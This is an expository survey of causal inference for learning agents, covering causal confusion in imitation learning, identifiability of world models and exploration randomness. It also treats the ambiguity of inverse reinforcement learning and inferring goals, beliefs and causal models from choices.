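Control engineers have long required inputs to be persistently exciting, which roughly means that they vary in enough independent ways over time. An input is persistently exciting of order two if no fixed weighted sum of two successive inputs is zero throughout the record. Without noise, the room's temperature and the input would both shrink to 0.4 of their previous values at each step, so the input would fail this test. Noise breaks that pattern, but u still equals −0.5x at every step. In a noisy system, the action therefore has to vary between occasions when the state is the same.

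### Information missing from the log

In the earlier example, the operator let the robot push a block only when the table was dry. Suppose a push succeeds with probability 0.9 on a dry table and 0.5 on a wet one, and the table is dry half the time. If the log does not record dryness, pushing appears to succeed 90% of the time, but a robot that always pushed would succeed only 70% of the time. Even if the log recorded dryness, back-door adjustment would be impossible because the log contains no pushes on a wet table. Pushing at random moments, whether the table was wet or dry, would avoid both problems.

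Imitation learning copies an expert's choices and so aims to avoid asking how the environment responds, but an imitator can go wrong even when it sees everything the expert saw. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light, but on the road it brakes only if the light is already on. With the dashboard masked, it has to learn from the pedestrians ahead.

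De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by another group in which this seems to have happened. A network that also received the car's recent positions predicted the expert's actions on held-out data better than one that did not (perplexity 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when the networks drove, the one that received past positions averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other. Past positions reveal past actions, which predict an expert's next action well but are often a poor basis for choosing one.

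De Haan and colleagues proposed training a network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by trying the resulting policies or by asking the expert what to do where they disagree. Both options require interaction beyond a fixed log. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needed no further interaction, but it assumed that the misleading variable was the previous action. The problem persists in newer systems. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learning to make coffee may track a bowl if the cup always stood next to it in the demonstrations. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that robot models that take written instructions often ignore them and follow the camera image. It concludes that each form of the problem has needed its own fix, and that none of these fixes has been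 shown to work on another form. Some researchers attribute the failures to the change in situations that occurs once the imitator's own actions affect what it observes. The two explanations are compatible, because relying on the wrong variable does no harm until its relation to the right action changes.

An imitator can also have too little information. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drone footage of drivers who respond to the tail light of the car in front, which the footage does not show. In a simplified version, the traffic situation Z and the light L are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The right action is X = 1 if Z and L are equal and X = 0 otherwise. The drivers always choose the right action and earn a reward of 1. But in the footage they choose each action half the time, whatever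 the value of Z. An imitator that copies these frequencies earns 0.5 on average, as does every other policy that depends only on Z.

They also give a graphical test for when copying works. The test is whether, after the arrows out of the action are deleted, some set of variables visible to the imitator d-separates the action from the reward. If such a set exists, the imitator can match the expert's reward by copying how often the expert chose each action for each value of those variables. For example, copying the frequencies for each Z would work if the light influenced drivers but did not affect the reward. If no such set exists, the graph alone cannot guarantee success, although the particular frequencies in a log sometimes can.

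Matching an expert's reward is a different problem from identifying the effect of an action. If an action affects the reward through a chain with no hidden causes, copying the expert's action frequencies reproduces the expert's average reward, even if nobody recorded the reward and the action's effect on it is unidentifiable. An effect can also be identifiable when the expert's reward cannot be matched. Suppose an expert's action copies a hidden coin flip, a machine passes the action on but reverses it at random one time in ten, and the reward is 1 if the machine's output matches the coin and 0 otherwise. If the log includes the output and the reward, the front-door formula gives an average reward of 0.5 for each action. The expert averages 0.9, which an imitator cannot match without seeing the coin.

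*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test to tasks with several decisions, again giving a necessary and sufficient condition. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) studies what changes if some variables are known to be independent only in certain circumstances. These results assume a known causal graph, which a log of demonstrations does not contain.

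### Recovering hidden states

Robots often learn from camera images, so they must infer the state as well as its dynamics. Observations can determine the state only up to a change of coordinates. Suppose a camera tracks an object on a table. One model may describe the object's position by distances east and north, and another by distances along two diagonal axes. If both models express the same dynamics and the same map from positions to images, each in its own coordinates, they predict the same images. Without further assumptions, the second model could also stretch and bend its coordinates in any reversible way and still predict the same images.

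*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) shows how assumptions can rule out nonlinear distortions of the state. LeJEPA trains a network to turn images into lists of numbers, called representations. It makes the representations of two nearby moments as similar as possible while keeping their overall distribution standard normal. Suppose the true state variables are independent and normal, and each has a correlation of 0.9 between the two moments. A linear function of the state then also has a correlation of 0.9, but a purely quadratic one has only 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73. The best representation is therefore linear, and with the fixed distribution it must be the true state up to a rotation or reflection. More data of this kind cannot remove that ambiguity, because rotating or reflecting a standard normal distribution leaves it unchanged.

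A rotation is harmless if the robot only has to minimise the distance to a goal. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in the rotated coordinates then gives the same actions and the same objective value. The rotation matters if the objective depends on a particular variable, such as the angle of one joint. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent state variables, additive noise and a distribution that does not change over time, only those with normally distributed states guarantee linear recovery.

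They tested this on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, whose state is the pair of joint angles. In one condition they drew the angles from a normal distribution, and in the other they took them from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm towards goals. The table gives R², which is 1 for a perfect linear fit and 0 or less for a fit no better than always guessing the average.

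| Training pairs | Representation from true angles | True angles from representation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlation 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Normal, correlation 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Goal-directed, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | 0.71 and −0.03 |
| Goal-directed, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.78 |
| Goal-directed, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.55 and 0.77 |

The goal-directed representations contained a good deal of information about the angles, but they distorted the coordinates, and plans based on them moved the arm along longer paths. The experiment does not isolate the cause, because it violated the theorem's assumptions in three ways. The goal-directed angles were not normally distributed, one joint was more predictable than the other, and the angles wrapped around at their limits.

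### A theorem with two margins

LeJEPA's guarantee covers states but not how they respond to actions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, July 2026) proves a result that covers both. The paper assumes that the state z is standard normal and that states and actions are jointly normal. The next state is z′ = Az + Ba + noise, where a is now the action and A and B are matrices. The learner observes only the action and an unknown but reversible function of the state. It trains an encoder to produce a standard normal representation, and a predictor to output the next representation from the current one and the action.

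The theorem requires two margins to be positive. The margin for states depends on how predictable the next state is. Each direction of the state has variance 1, so the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of Az + Ba lie between 0 and 1 and give the predictable share of the variance in each direction. The margin is the smallest share minus the square of the largest. If the shares are 0.6 and 0.5, the margin is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14. In this case, at most 0.36 of the variance of a nonlinear function of the state is predictable, so even the least predictable direction of the state is more predictable than any such function. If the shares are 0.6 and 0.3, the margin is negative and the theorem does not apply.

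The margin for transitions is the variance of the action among cases with the same state, measured in the direction where it is smallest. It is zero for a controller that sets u = −0.5x exactly, and 0.01 if the controller adds a disturbance with standard deviation 0.1. If both margins are positive, the best possible encoder and predictor recover the state and its average response to every action, up to the same rotation or reflection. This includes actions far from the usual ones, because an unlimited sample from a normal distribution contains actions of every size.

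The transition margin also limits how much a good fit tells us when training is imperfect. For any small excess error on logged data, there is a predictor with that error whose excess error is 1/margin times as large when actions vary independently around their usual values with variance 1. For a margin of 0.01, the factor is 100, as in the heating example. Other predictors may do better or worse.

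Zhang, Guan and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with two-dimensional states and actions, using 100,000 transitions per run. When the policy had no random component, the networks predicted the results of logged actions accurately but those of other actions badly. Adding randomness improved predictions for the other actions and the plans based on them, until planning errors almost disappeared. Recovery of the state got gradually worse as its margin fell from positive to negative, so a positive margin, though sufficient, is apparently not necessary. The theorem does not cover nonlinear dynamics, finite samples or images that hide part of the state.

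### How much randomness?

When several agents act together, a shared plan can confound the effect of any one agent's action. A car may move off just as its neighbour does because both drivers saw the light turn green. Ghosh and colleagues assume that such plans affect the next state only through the agents' recorded actions. Adjusting for the other agents' actions then removes the confounding. If a is one agent's action, b the actions of the others and h the recorded history, the effect on the next state s′ is

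P(s′ | do(a), h) = Σ_b P(s′ | a, b, h) P(b | h).

The formula requires data on each combination of actions, so the agents in the experiments chose randomly some of the time. The experiments used 1,240 models trained on 295 datasets from three simulated tasks: opening two doors in order, navigating without collisions, and passing in a narrow corridor. In the navigation and corridor tasks, raising the share of random actions from 1% to 99% reduced prediction error on an unfamiliar, adversarial policy by one to two orders of magnitude. The door task showed no clear improvement until the experiments used about 24 times as much data, and then the error fell roughly tenfold.

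Most of the models also received a causal graph that a discovery algorithm had extracted from the logs. Among comparable models, those with more accurate graphs predicted better, but randomness was a confounder that improved both the graphs and the predictions. The correlation between graph error and prediction error was 0.59, and it fell to −0.01 when randomness was held fixed. Among models that never received a graph, the correlation was 0.69. The graph did help when agents with a limited view entered unfamiliar parts of a longer room, where models with the graph had about half the error of those without it.

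More randomness is not always better, because agents that act at random rarely reach the situations that require skill. In the corridor task, data with 99% random actions covered only 13% of the states in which the agents have to coordinate. In tic-tac-toe, 2,955 fully random games are enough to cover 90% of all boards, while a million games with 25% random moves cover slightly less than 90%. But 28% random moves are best for learning what follows a single departure from expert play. At that rate, 112 games cover 90% of the cases, while 100 fully random games cover only 32%.

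Independent randomness also requires more data as the number of agents grows. If each of four agents acts randomly one time in ten, all four do so together only once in 10,000 steps on average. Targeted randomness can require much less data. In tic-tac-toe, making one random move per game, at a random point, covers the single departures from the policy with 49 times fewer games than making every move at random. Limiting random actions matters even more outside a simulator, where they can cause real damage. Ghosh and colleagues advise against uniform randomisation there without a separate safety system.

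## What do an agent's choices reveal about its goals and beliefs?

A mouse lives in a box with a warm room and a cold room. Once a minute it presses one of two levers. The red lever moves it to the warm room, or keeps it there, and the blue lever does the same for the cold room. The mouse presses red 80% of the time, whichever room it is in. It may do so because it likes warmth, or because it likes the red lever.

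Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning task of inferring a reward from an agent's behaviour. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman posed a version of this problem when he asked whether optimal policies reveal the coefficients of a quadratic cost (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). The reward is not identifiable even when the observer knows the transition probabilities and the exact policy, and the agent understands its environment and makes no systematic mistakes.

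### Changes to the reward that cancel out

Most models of this kind discount future rewards. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as one that arrives now, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. An optimal agent maximises the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

Like doubling every reward, adding a constant to each one leaves an optimal agent's behaviour unchanged. If every reward is zero, all policies are optimal, so no behaviour can rule out an agent that wants nothing. Shaping is a subtler change. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, and replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s with

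r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. On average, the agent gains γΦ(s′) as it moves to s′ and pays Φ(s′) one step later. Discounting makes the later payment worth γΦ(s′) at the time of the move, so the two cancel. Over a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published this result in 1999.

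If an agent is optimal, shaping is only one source of ambiguity about its reward. Its choices show which action is best but not by how much, so lowering the reward for an action it never takes would not change its behaviour.

### Softmax choices

The figure of 80% is more informative if the probability of each action reflects how good the action is. In the softmax model, the probability of action a in state s is

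π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then carrying on as usual, and V(s) is the value of being in state s:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b).

A more general version divides Q by a temperature, which sets how random the choices are. Observing behaviour is not enough to separate the temperature from the scale of the reward, so *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the standard practice of setting the temperature to 1.

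The softmax formula has two common justifications. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent usually gets a bonus for unpredictability, equal to the entropy of its choice probabilities. In economics, dynamic discrete choice models assume that the agent always takes the best action, but that each action's reward includes a random shock that only the agent can see. John Rust used such a model in 1987 to study one manager's decisions about when to replace bus engines. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models produce exactly the same behaviour if the shocks have a Gumbel distribution of the right scale. In that case, no record of the mouse's choices could show whether it likes variety or is responding to random shocks in its rewards.

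Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting for Q and rearranging, we get

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows π but not V, and Cao and colleagues prove that any function V is possible. If r is defined by this formula for an arbitrary V, then Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s). Since the probabilities π(a | s) add up to 1, log Σ_b exp Q(s, b) equals V(s), as the model requires. These equations have only one solution when γ is less than 1, so an agent with reward r has the values V and the policy π.

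Two compatible rewards, one from V₁ and the other from V₂, differ by a shaping term with Φ = V₁ − V₂. So for a softmax agent in a known environment, shaping is the only ambiguity. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one value of V for each state.

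Setting V to zero gives the simplest compatible reward, log π, which rewards the agent for doing what it already tends to do. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that fitting a reward of this form to demonstrations is equivalent to fitting the policy directly, so inferring a reward this way adds nothing to imitation.

### What the mouse might want

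Let γ = 0.5, and suppose the mouse gets a reward of m for each minute that it starts in the warm room and a reward of ℓ each time it presses the red lever. The levers work the same way in both rooms, so starting a minute in the warm room is worth m more than starting it in the cold one. Pressing red is therefore worth ℓ + 0.5m more than pressing blue. In the softmax model this difference must equal log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so the behaviour determines only the sum ℓ + 0.5m, just as the slope in the fertiliser example gave only a + c.

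| Motive | m, for warmth | ℓ, for pressing red |
|---|---|---|
| Likes warmth | 2.77 | 0 |
| Likes the red lever | 0 | 1.39 |
| Dislikes warmth but loves the red lever | −2 | 2.39 |

The first two rewards differ by a shaping term whose potential Φ is 2.77 in the warm room and 0 in the cold one. The logarithm of the policy, −0.22 for red and −1.61 for blue, equals the second reward minus a constant.

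An observer can answer some questions without knowing which of the three motives the mouse has. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the difference in value between any two policies in the same environment is identifiable, and that one can compute it by using log π in place of the unknown reward. For example, always pressing red is worth 2.77 more to the mouse than always pressing blue, whichever row of the table is correct.

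### A change of wiring

If an experimenter swaps the wires, so that red leads to the cold room and blue to the warm one, then once the mouse has learned this, pressing red is worth ℓ − 0.5m more than pressing blue. A mouse that likes warmth will press red 20% of the time, while one that likes the red lever will still press it 80% of the time. Two rewards that were equivalent before the swap now make different levers the better choice.

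This is because the shaping term averages over next states, and that average depends on the transition probabilities. In the original box, a reward for pressing red was equivalent to a reward for arriving in the warm room. After the swap, only the reward for arriving still differs from the reward for warmth by a shaping term. Shaping that depends on the actual next state leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment, but someone who observes only one environment cannot distinguish it from a reward for the action that usually leads to that state.

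An algorithm that returns one reward must therefore choose among the compatible ones. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose with a least-squares rule and make clear that this does not remove the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare ways of acting in a new environment when many rewards remain possible. Using an arbitrary compatible reward often fails. Guarding against the worst case can be too cautious, and averaging requires a choice of weights. Even giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others before any data are observed.

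### Ways to identify the reward

If the observer can also watch the mouse after the swap, they can work out both ℓ and m, because the first environment gives ℓ + 0.5m and the second gives ℓ − 0.5m. In the same way, data from a second policy separated the two coefficients of the heating system.

Observing choices under a different discount factor can also show whether the mouse likes the warmth or the lever. If the same mouse, or another with the same reward, had γ = 0.9, its preference for red would be ℓ + 0.9m. It would press red 92% of the time if it liked warmth and 80% of the time if it liked the lever. However, the observer has to know the discount factors. If γ is unknown, even when the observer knows that a mouse cares only about warmth, its choices could reflect a strong liking for warmth and little patience, or a weak liking and more patience.

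Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two softmax agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each agent's policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of that agent's unknown values, V₁ or V₂. Equating the two formulas gives one linear equation for each state and action. The solution is never unique, because adding a constant to every reward changes the values but not the behaviour. If the solutions differ only in this way, the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

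Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. Let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. They place I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side for each action, then stack these blocks for all the actions. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. For the mouse before and after the swap, the matrix is 4 × 4 and has rank 3, as required.

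The condition often holds. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in every one. But the condition always fails if the state includes something that changes independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state. Suppose the mouse enjoys hearing rain on the roof. Nothing it does affects the rain, so its choices can't reveal this pleasure, however many boxes are used. In a model of company investment with 400 states, where productivity changes by itself, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. The reward became identifiable once the researchers assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital and new investment.

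Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change the rank of a matrix. If the two environments are nearly the same, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the policies lead to large errors in the reward.

A single environment is enough if the observer already knows part of the reward. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar gave the classic result in 2002, for the case where the reward of one action is known in every state. V is then the only unknown in the formula for that action's reward. The formula has a unique solution for V, which gives the rewards of all the other actions. Economists often assign zero to such a reference action. Van der Laan and colleagues consider this reasonable for an outside option, such as a customer's decision to buy nothing. But the assigned reward can greatly affect the conclusions. If we assume that pressing blue always earns the mouse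 zero, we get m = 0 and ℓ = 1.39, so the mouse likes the lever. This assumption rules out a liking for warmth, because a mouse that likes warmth is rewarded in the warm room whichever lever it presses. If we instead assume that the reward depends only on the room, we get the opposite answer, and the data fit both assumptions equally well.

A deadline can also help identify the reward. If the experiment ends after a fixed number of minutes, the room that the last press leads to doesn't matter, so a mouse that cares only about warmth will press the two levers equally often in the final minute. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which such changes in behaviour identify the reward up to a constant, provided the reward stays the same throughout. If the reward can change every minute, the ambiguity returns. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy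 Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, reduce it by looking for the reward that changes as few times as possible.

### Unknown rationality

These methods assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. People are biased, forgetful and short-sighted, so they often fail to do what would serve their goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent the step from reward to actions as a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. An observer who sees only the policy has to infer both the planner and the reward.

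They prove that any reward is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line, since there is always a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward is. For a mouse that always presses red in the original box, the compatible pairs include these:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Makes the total reward as large as possible | Likes warmth |
| Makes the total reward as small as possible | Dislikes warmth |
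| Presses red whatever the reward is | Zero |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for pressing red, 0 for pressing blue |

Swapping the wires no longer shows whether the mouse likes warmth. If it switches to blue, it may like warmth and plan well, or dislike warmth and plan as badly as possible. An assistant designed to help the mouse has no safe policy either. For any policy it follows, some reward compatible with the mouse's behaviour makes its regret at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

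A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the bizarre pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy and takes only a short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two pairs in the table are close to this minimum because they need only a description of the policy and another short instruction. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes a short instruction, so a person's true reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

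The argument does not yet show that simplicity favours the wrong answer, because "close to the minimum" means within some constant. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves the probability, so a gap of only 20 bits would make the simpler pair about a million times more probable. The constant also depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible pair could have the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which the basic instructions are short.

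They also argue that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones because it contains information that the policy lacks. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of these people's preferences has to specify how much of each offer was a mistake, which their behaviour alone does not determine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and within one person over time. This part of the argument is plausible, but they present it as a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative evidence.

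The fact that goals can compress behaviour does not rule out degenerate pairs either. The shortest description of a chess player's moves may well be "search for a move that leads to checkmate", which already contains a goal and a planner. But a degenerate pair can use the same search to generate the moves, with an added statement that the player would have made them whatever the reward was. That statement is short, so it adds little to the length of the description. An observer could still take the goal from the shortest program, but that would be a further assumption about what counts as a goal.

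People seem to understand one another's goals and often agree about what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Asking people what they want still requires such assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires assuming that people mostly know and say what they want.

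A modest assumption can rule out many explanations of an agent's behaviour. For example, if we assume that the mouse does better by its own standards than it would by pressing levers at random, we can rule out that it dislikes warmth and plans as badly as possible. The softmax model is a much stronger assumption, and leaves shaping as the only ambiguity. But it can be seriously wrong when mistakes are systematic. If someone keeps smoking while wanting to stop, we would wrongly conclude from a softmax model that they want to smoke.

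### Unknown beliefs

Even a perfectly rational agent may have false beliefs. Suppose the mouse cares only about warmth and follows the softmax model. Pressing red is then worth 0.5m(p − q) more to it than pressing blue, where p and q are its own estimates of the chance that red and blue lead to the warm room. Several combinations give the observed preference of 1.39:

| Reward for warmth, m | Belief about red, p | Belief about blue, q |
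|---|---|---|
| 2.77 | 1 | 0 |
| 5.55 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| −2.77 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the mouse dislikes warmth and believes each lever does what the other does. An observer who knows m can use the same equation to learn about the mouse's beliefs, but one who knows neither m nor the beliefs cannot separate the two.

Leonard Savage's theorem, from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), is the classic attempt to infer a person's goals and beliefs from their choices. Savage considered a person who ranks acts. An act assigns a consequence to each state of the world, such as £10 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Savage's axioms require the ranking to be complete and consistent. They also require that states in which two acts have the same consequence make no difference to the choice between them, and that the ranking of consequences is the same in every state the person considers possible.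 If the axioms hold, the person ranks acts by expected utility, with a unique probability for each event and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

The uniqueness depends on an assumption that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Let u(x) be the utility of £x, and consider two people:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.25 |
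| Probability of dry weather | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Utility of £x if it rains | u(x) | 2u(x) |
| Utility of £x if it stays dry | u(x) | 2u(x)/3 |

For an act that pays £x if it rains and £y if it stays dry, the first person's expected utility is 0.5u(x) + 0.5u(y). The second person's is 0.25 × 2u(x) + 0.75 × 2u(y)/3, which is equal. The two therefore make the same choice between any two acts. The second thinks rain is less likely but values money three times as much when it rains, perhaps to pay for a taxi. Savage's theorem gives both a probability of 0.5 for rain, which is wrong for the second person, whose probability is 0.25.

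The same construction works for any number of states. We can replace the probability p(s) of each state s with any other positive probability q(s) if we multiply the utility in that state by p(s)/q(s). Without the assumption of state-independent utility, choices among acts reveal only which states a person treats as impossible. Savage's axioms cannot justify this assumption, because both people satisfy them. In the fertiliser example, the assumption that soil quality was unrelated to fertiliser use was untestable for the same reason.

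One defence is to describe consequences more fully, for example as "£10 and a dry walk home", so that their utility no longer depends on the weather. But Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every possible act, including one that assigns "£10 and a walk home in the rain" to dry weather. It is unclear what it would mean to choose such an act.

Watching people respond to new information does not help either. A weather forecast multiplies the odds of rain by the same factor for both people, so they still make the same choices. Their choices would differ if they could influence the weather. If both will receive £10 whatever the weather, only the second person has a reason to pay for rain, because the money is worth more to them when it rains.

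### Causal beliefs

People's choices between interventions can reveal what they think causes what. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) study a decision-maker who ranks actions such as do(Y = y). The actions can be conditional, as in "if inflation is high, raise the interest rate". The decision-maker can set only endogenous variables, which depend on other variables in the model. Factors outside the model determine exogenous variables, such as whether it rains.

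Suppose a central banker ranks two plans for a particular economic situation. One is to raise the interest rate, and the other is to raise it and also force unemployment to be high. If she is indifferent between them, either she thinks the higher rate would lead to high unemployment anyway, or she does not mind the difference. In general, Halpern and Piermont take indifference between do(Y = y) and do(Y = y, Z = z) in a given situation to mean that the agent thinks setting Y to y would make Z equal to z. By asking her to rank such plans with the other variables held fixed, we can work out which variables she thinks affect Z directly, and how.

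Halpern and Piermont state five axioms for these preferences. The first lets an observer represent the ranking with probabilities and utilities. The second requires that the decision-maker is uncertain only about the exogenous variables, not about the equations that determine the other variables. The others require that every intervention gives each variable some value, that setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing, and that no variable affects itself through a loop. A ranking satisfies all five if and only if it orders the options by expected utility for some acyclic structural causal model with some probabilities and utilities.

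For every setting of the exogenous variables that the decision-maker considers possible, the causal model is unique exactly when only one value of each variable passes the indifference test. This condition fails if she does not care about a variable. For example, a banker who does not care what the exchange rate is, and thinks it affects nothing she cares about, will be indifferent to every way of fixing it, so her choices cannot reveal what she thinks determines it.

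Even when an agent's preferences determine a unique causal model, they do not determine the probabilities. In this theory utility can depend on every variable, including the exogenous ones, so, as in the rain example, we can change the probabilities and adjust the utilities to compensate without changing any preference. Choices between actions that change the exogenous variables would distinguish these combinations, but the theory does not allow such actions. Preferences over interventions can therefore reveal what the banker thinks a higher interest rate would do in each economic situation, but not how likely she thinks each situation is.

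The model describes what the decision-maker believes, which may be false. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives the example of a voter who sees interest rates and prices rise together and blames the central bank for the inflation it is trying to fight. The voter's preferences would reveal a model in which raising interest rates causes inflation.

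The theorem also requires far more data than anyone could collect by watching real decisions. With three endogenous variables and one exogenous variable, each with two values, there are 27 basic interventions, including doing nothing. A conditional plan assigns one of these to each of the 16 possible situations, so there are about 8 × 10²² plans. The theorem assumes that the observer knows how the decision-maker ranks them all.

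## Does an agent that adapts to changes reveal a causal model?

The central banker's preferences reveal her causal model, which may be false. But if an agent keeps making good decisions after many different changes to its environment, its decisions can reveal the environment's actual causal structure. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a theorem of this kind in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, and it covers even variables that neither the agent nor the observer can see.

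In this setting, an agent makes one decision, perhaps after observing some variables, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The observer knows the utility function and has a list of the environment variables, which includes every common cause of any two of them, but does not know how the variables affect one another or how probable their values are. In each trial, someone changes the environment and tells the agent what the change is. The observer then sees the agent's policy.

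The changes include local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a fixed function of that value, such as setting it to 1, adding 5 to it, or swapping yes and no. The function cannot involve other variables, so specifying a local intervention doesn't require knowing the causal graph. The changes also include mixtures, which carry out one of several local interventions with stated probabilities. A change can also hide some of the agent's observations.

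### Finding a probability from a switch

Suppose a doctor has to choose between two drugs. Drug A cures patients whose stomachs are acidic (X = 1), and drug B cures those whose stomachs are not (X = 0). Nobody can measure the acidity. Utility is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. The doctor prescribes B. If she is maximising the cure rate, we can infer only that p, the probability that X = 1, is at most 0.5.

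Now the hospital makes the stomachs of a random share α of patients acidic, and tells the doctor what α is. The probability of an acidic stomach becomes

(1 − α)p + α.

As α rises from zero, an optimal doctor switches from B to A when this probability reaches 0.5. If she switches at α = 0.2, then 0.8p + 0.2 = 0.5, so p = 0.375.

The same method works for other decisions. Let Δ(σ) be the expected utility of A minus that of B under some intervention σ. Choose a second intervention σ′ that sets every direct cause of utility to a known value and makes the other decision better. The observer can calculate Δ(σ′) from the utility function. If σ′ replaces σ in a share α of cases, the agent switches when

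(1 − α)Δ(σ) + αΔ(σ′) = 0,

and the observer can solve this for Δ(σ). In the example, Δ(σ′) is 1 and α is 0.2, so Δ(σ) is −0.25. This is the difference between cure rates of 37.5% with A and 62.5% with B.

Richens and Everitt's algorithm estimates the switch point by trying random values of α and counting how often the agent makes each decision. Since an optimal agent switches only once here, repeatedly halving the interval would be faster, and ten trials would locate the switch to within a thousandth.

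### From switch points to arrows

Let W record whether a patient drinks coffee, which may affect acidity. The hospital can impose a rule about coffee and then look for the switch point again.

| Rule about coffee | Drug at α = 0 | Change made to a share α of stomachs | Switch point | P(X = 1) under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | B | Made acidic | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| Nobody drinks it | B | Made acidic | 1/3 | 0.25 |
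| Everybody drinks it | A | Made non-acidic | 1/3 | 0.75 |

In the last row the doctor already prescribes A, so the hospital has to reduce acidity to make her switch, and the equation is (1 − α)p = 0.5.

The rules about coffee change how common acidity is, so coffee affects acidity. If acidity affected coffee drinking instead, all three rows would give 0.375. Since the two variables have no common cause, the last two rows also give the conditional probabilities of acidity without and with coffee. Solving 0.25(1 − w) + 0.75w = 0.375 gives the share of coffee drinkers, w = 0.25. The observer then has the complete causal model of coffee drinking and acidity, although neither the observer nor the doctor ever saw either variable. A survey of the two variables, however large, could not have shown which one affects the other.

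With more variables, the observer starts at the direct causes of utility and works backwards. To find the direct causes of a variable C, they hold the other variables fixed, except those on the path from C to the utility, whose mechanisms they have already worked out. A switch point then gives the probability of a value of C. If changing just one of the fixed variables changes this probability, that variable is a direct cause of C.

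### What optimal policies determine

Richens and Everitt's first theorem states that, for almost all tasks of this kind, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all direct and indirect causes of utility. These causes can include a symptom that affects utility only through the agent's decision. The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the environment variables that influence utility, and that different environments can require different policies.

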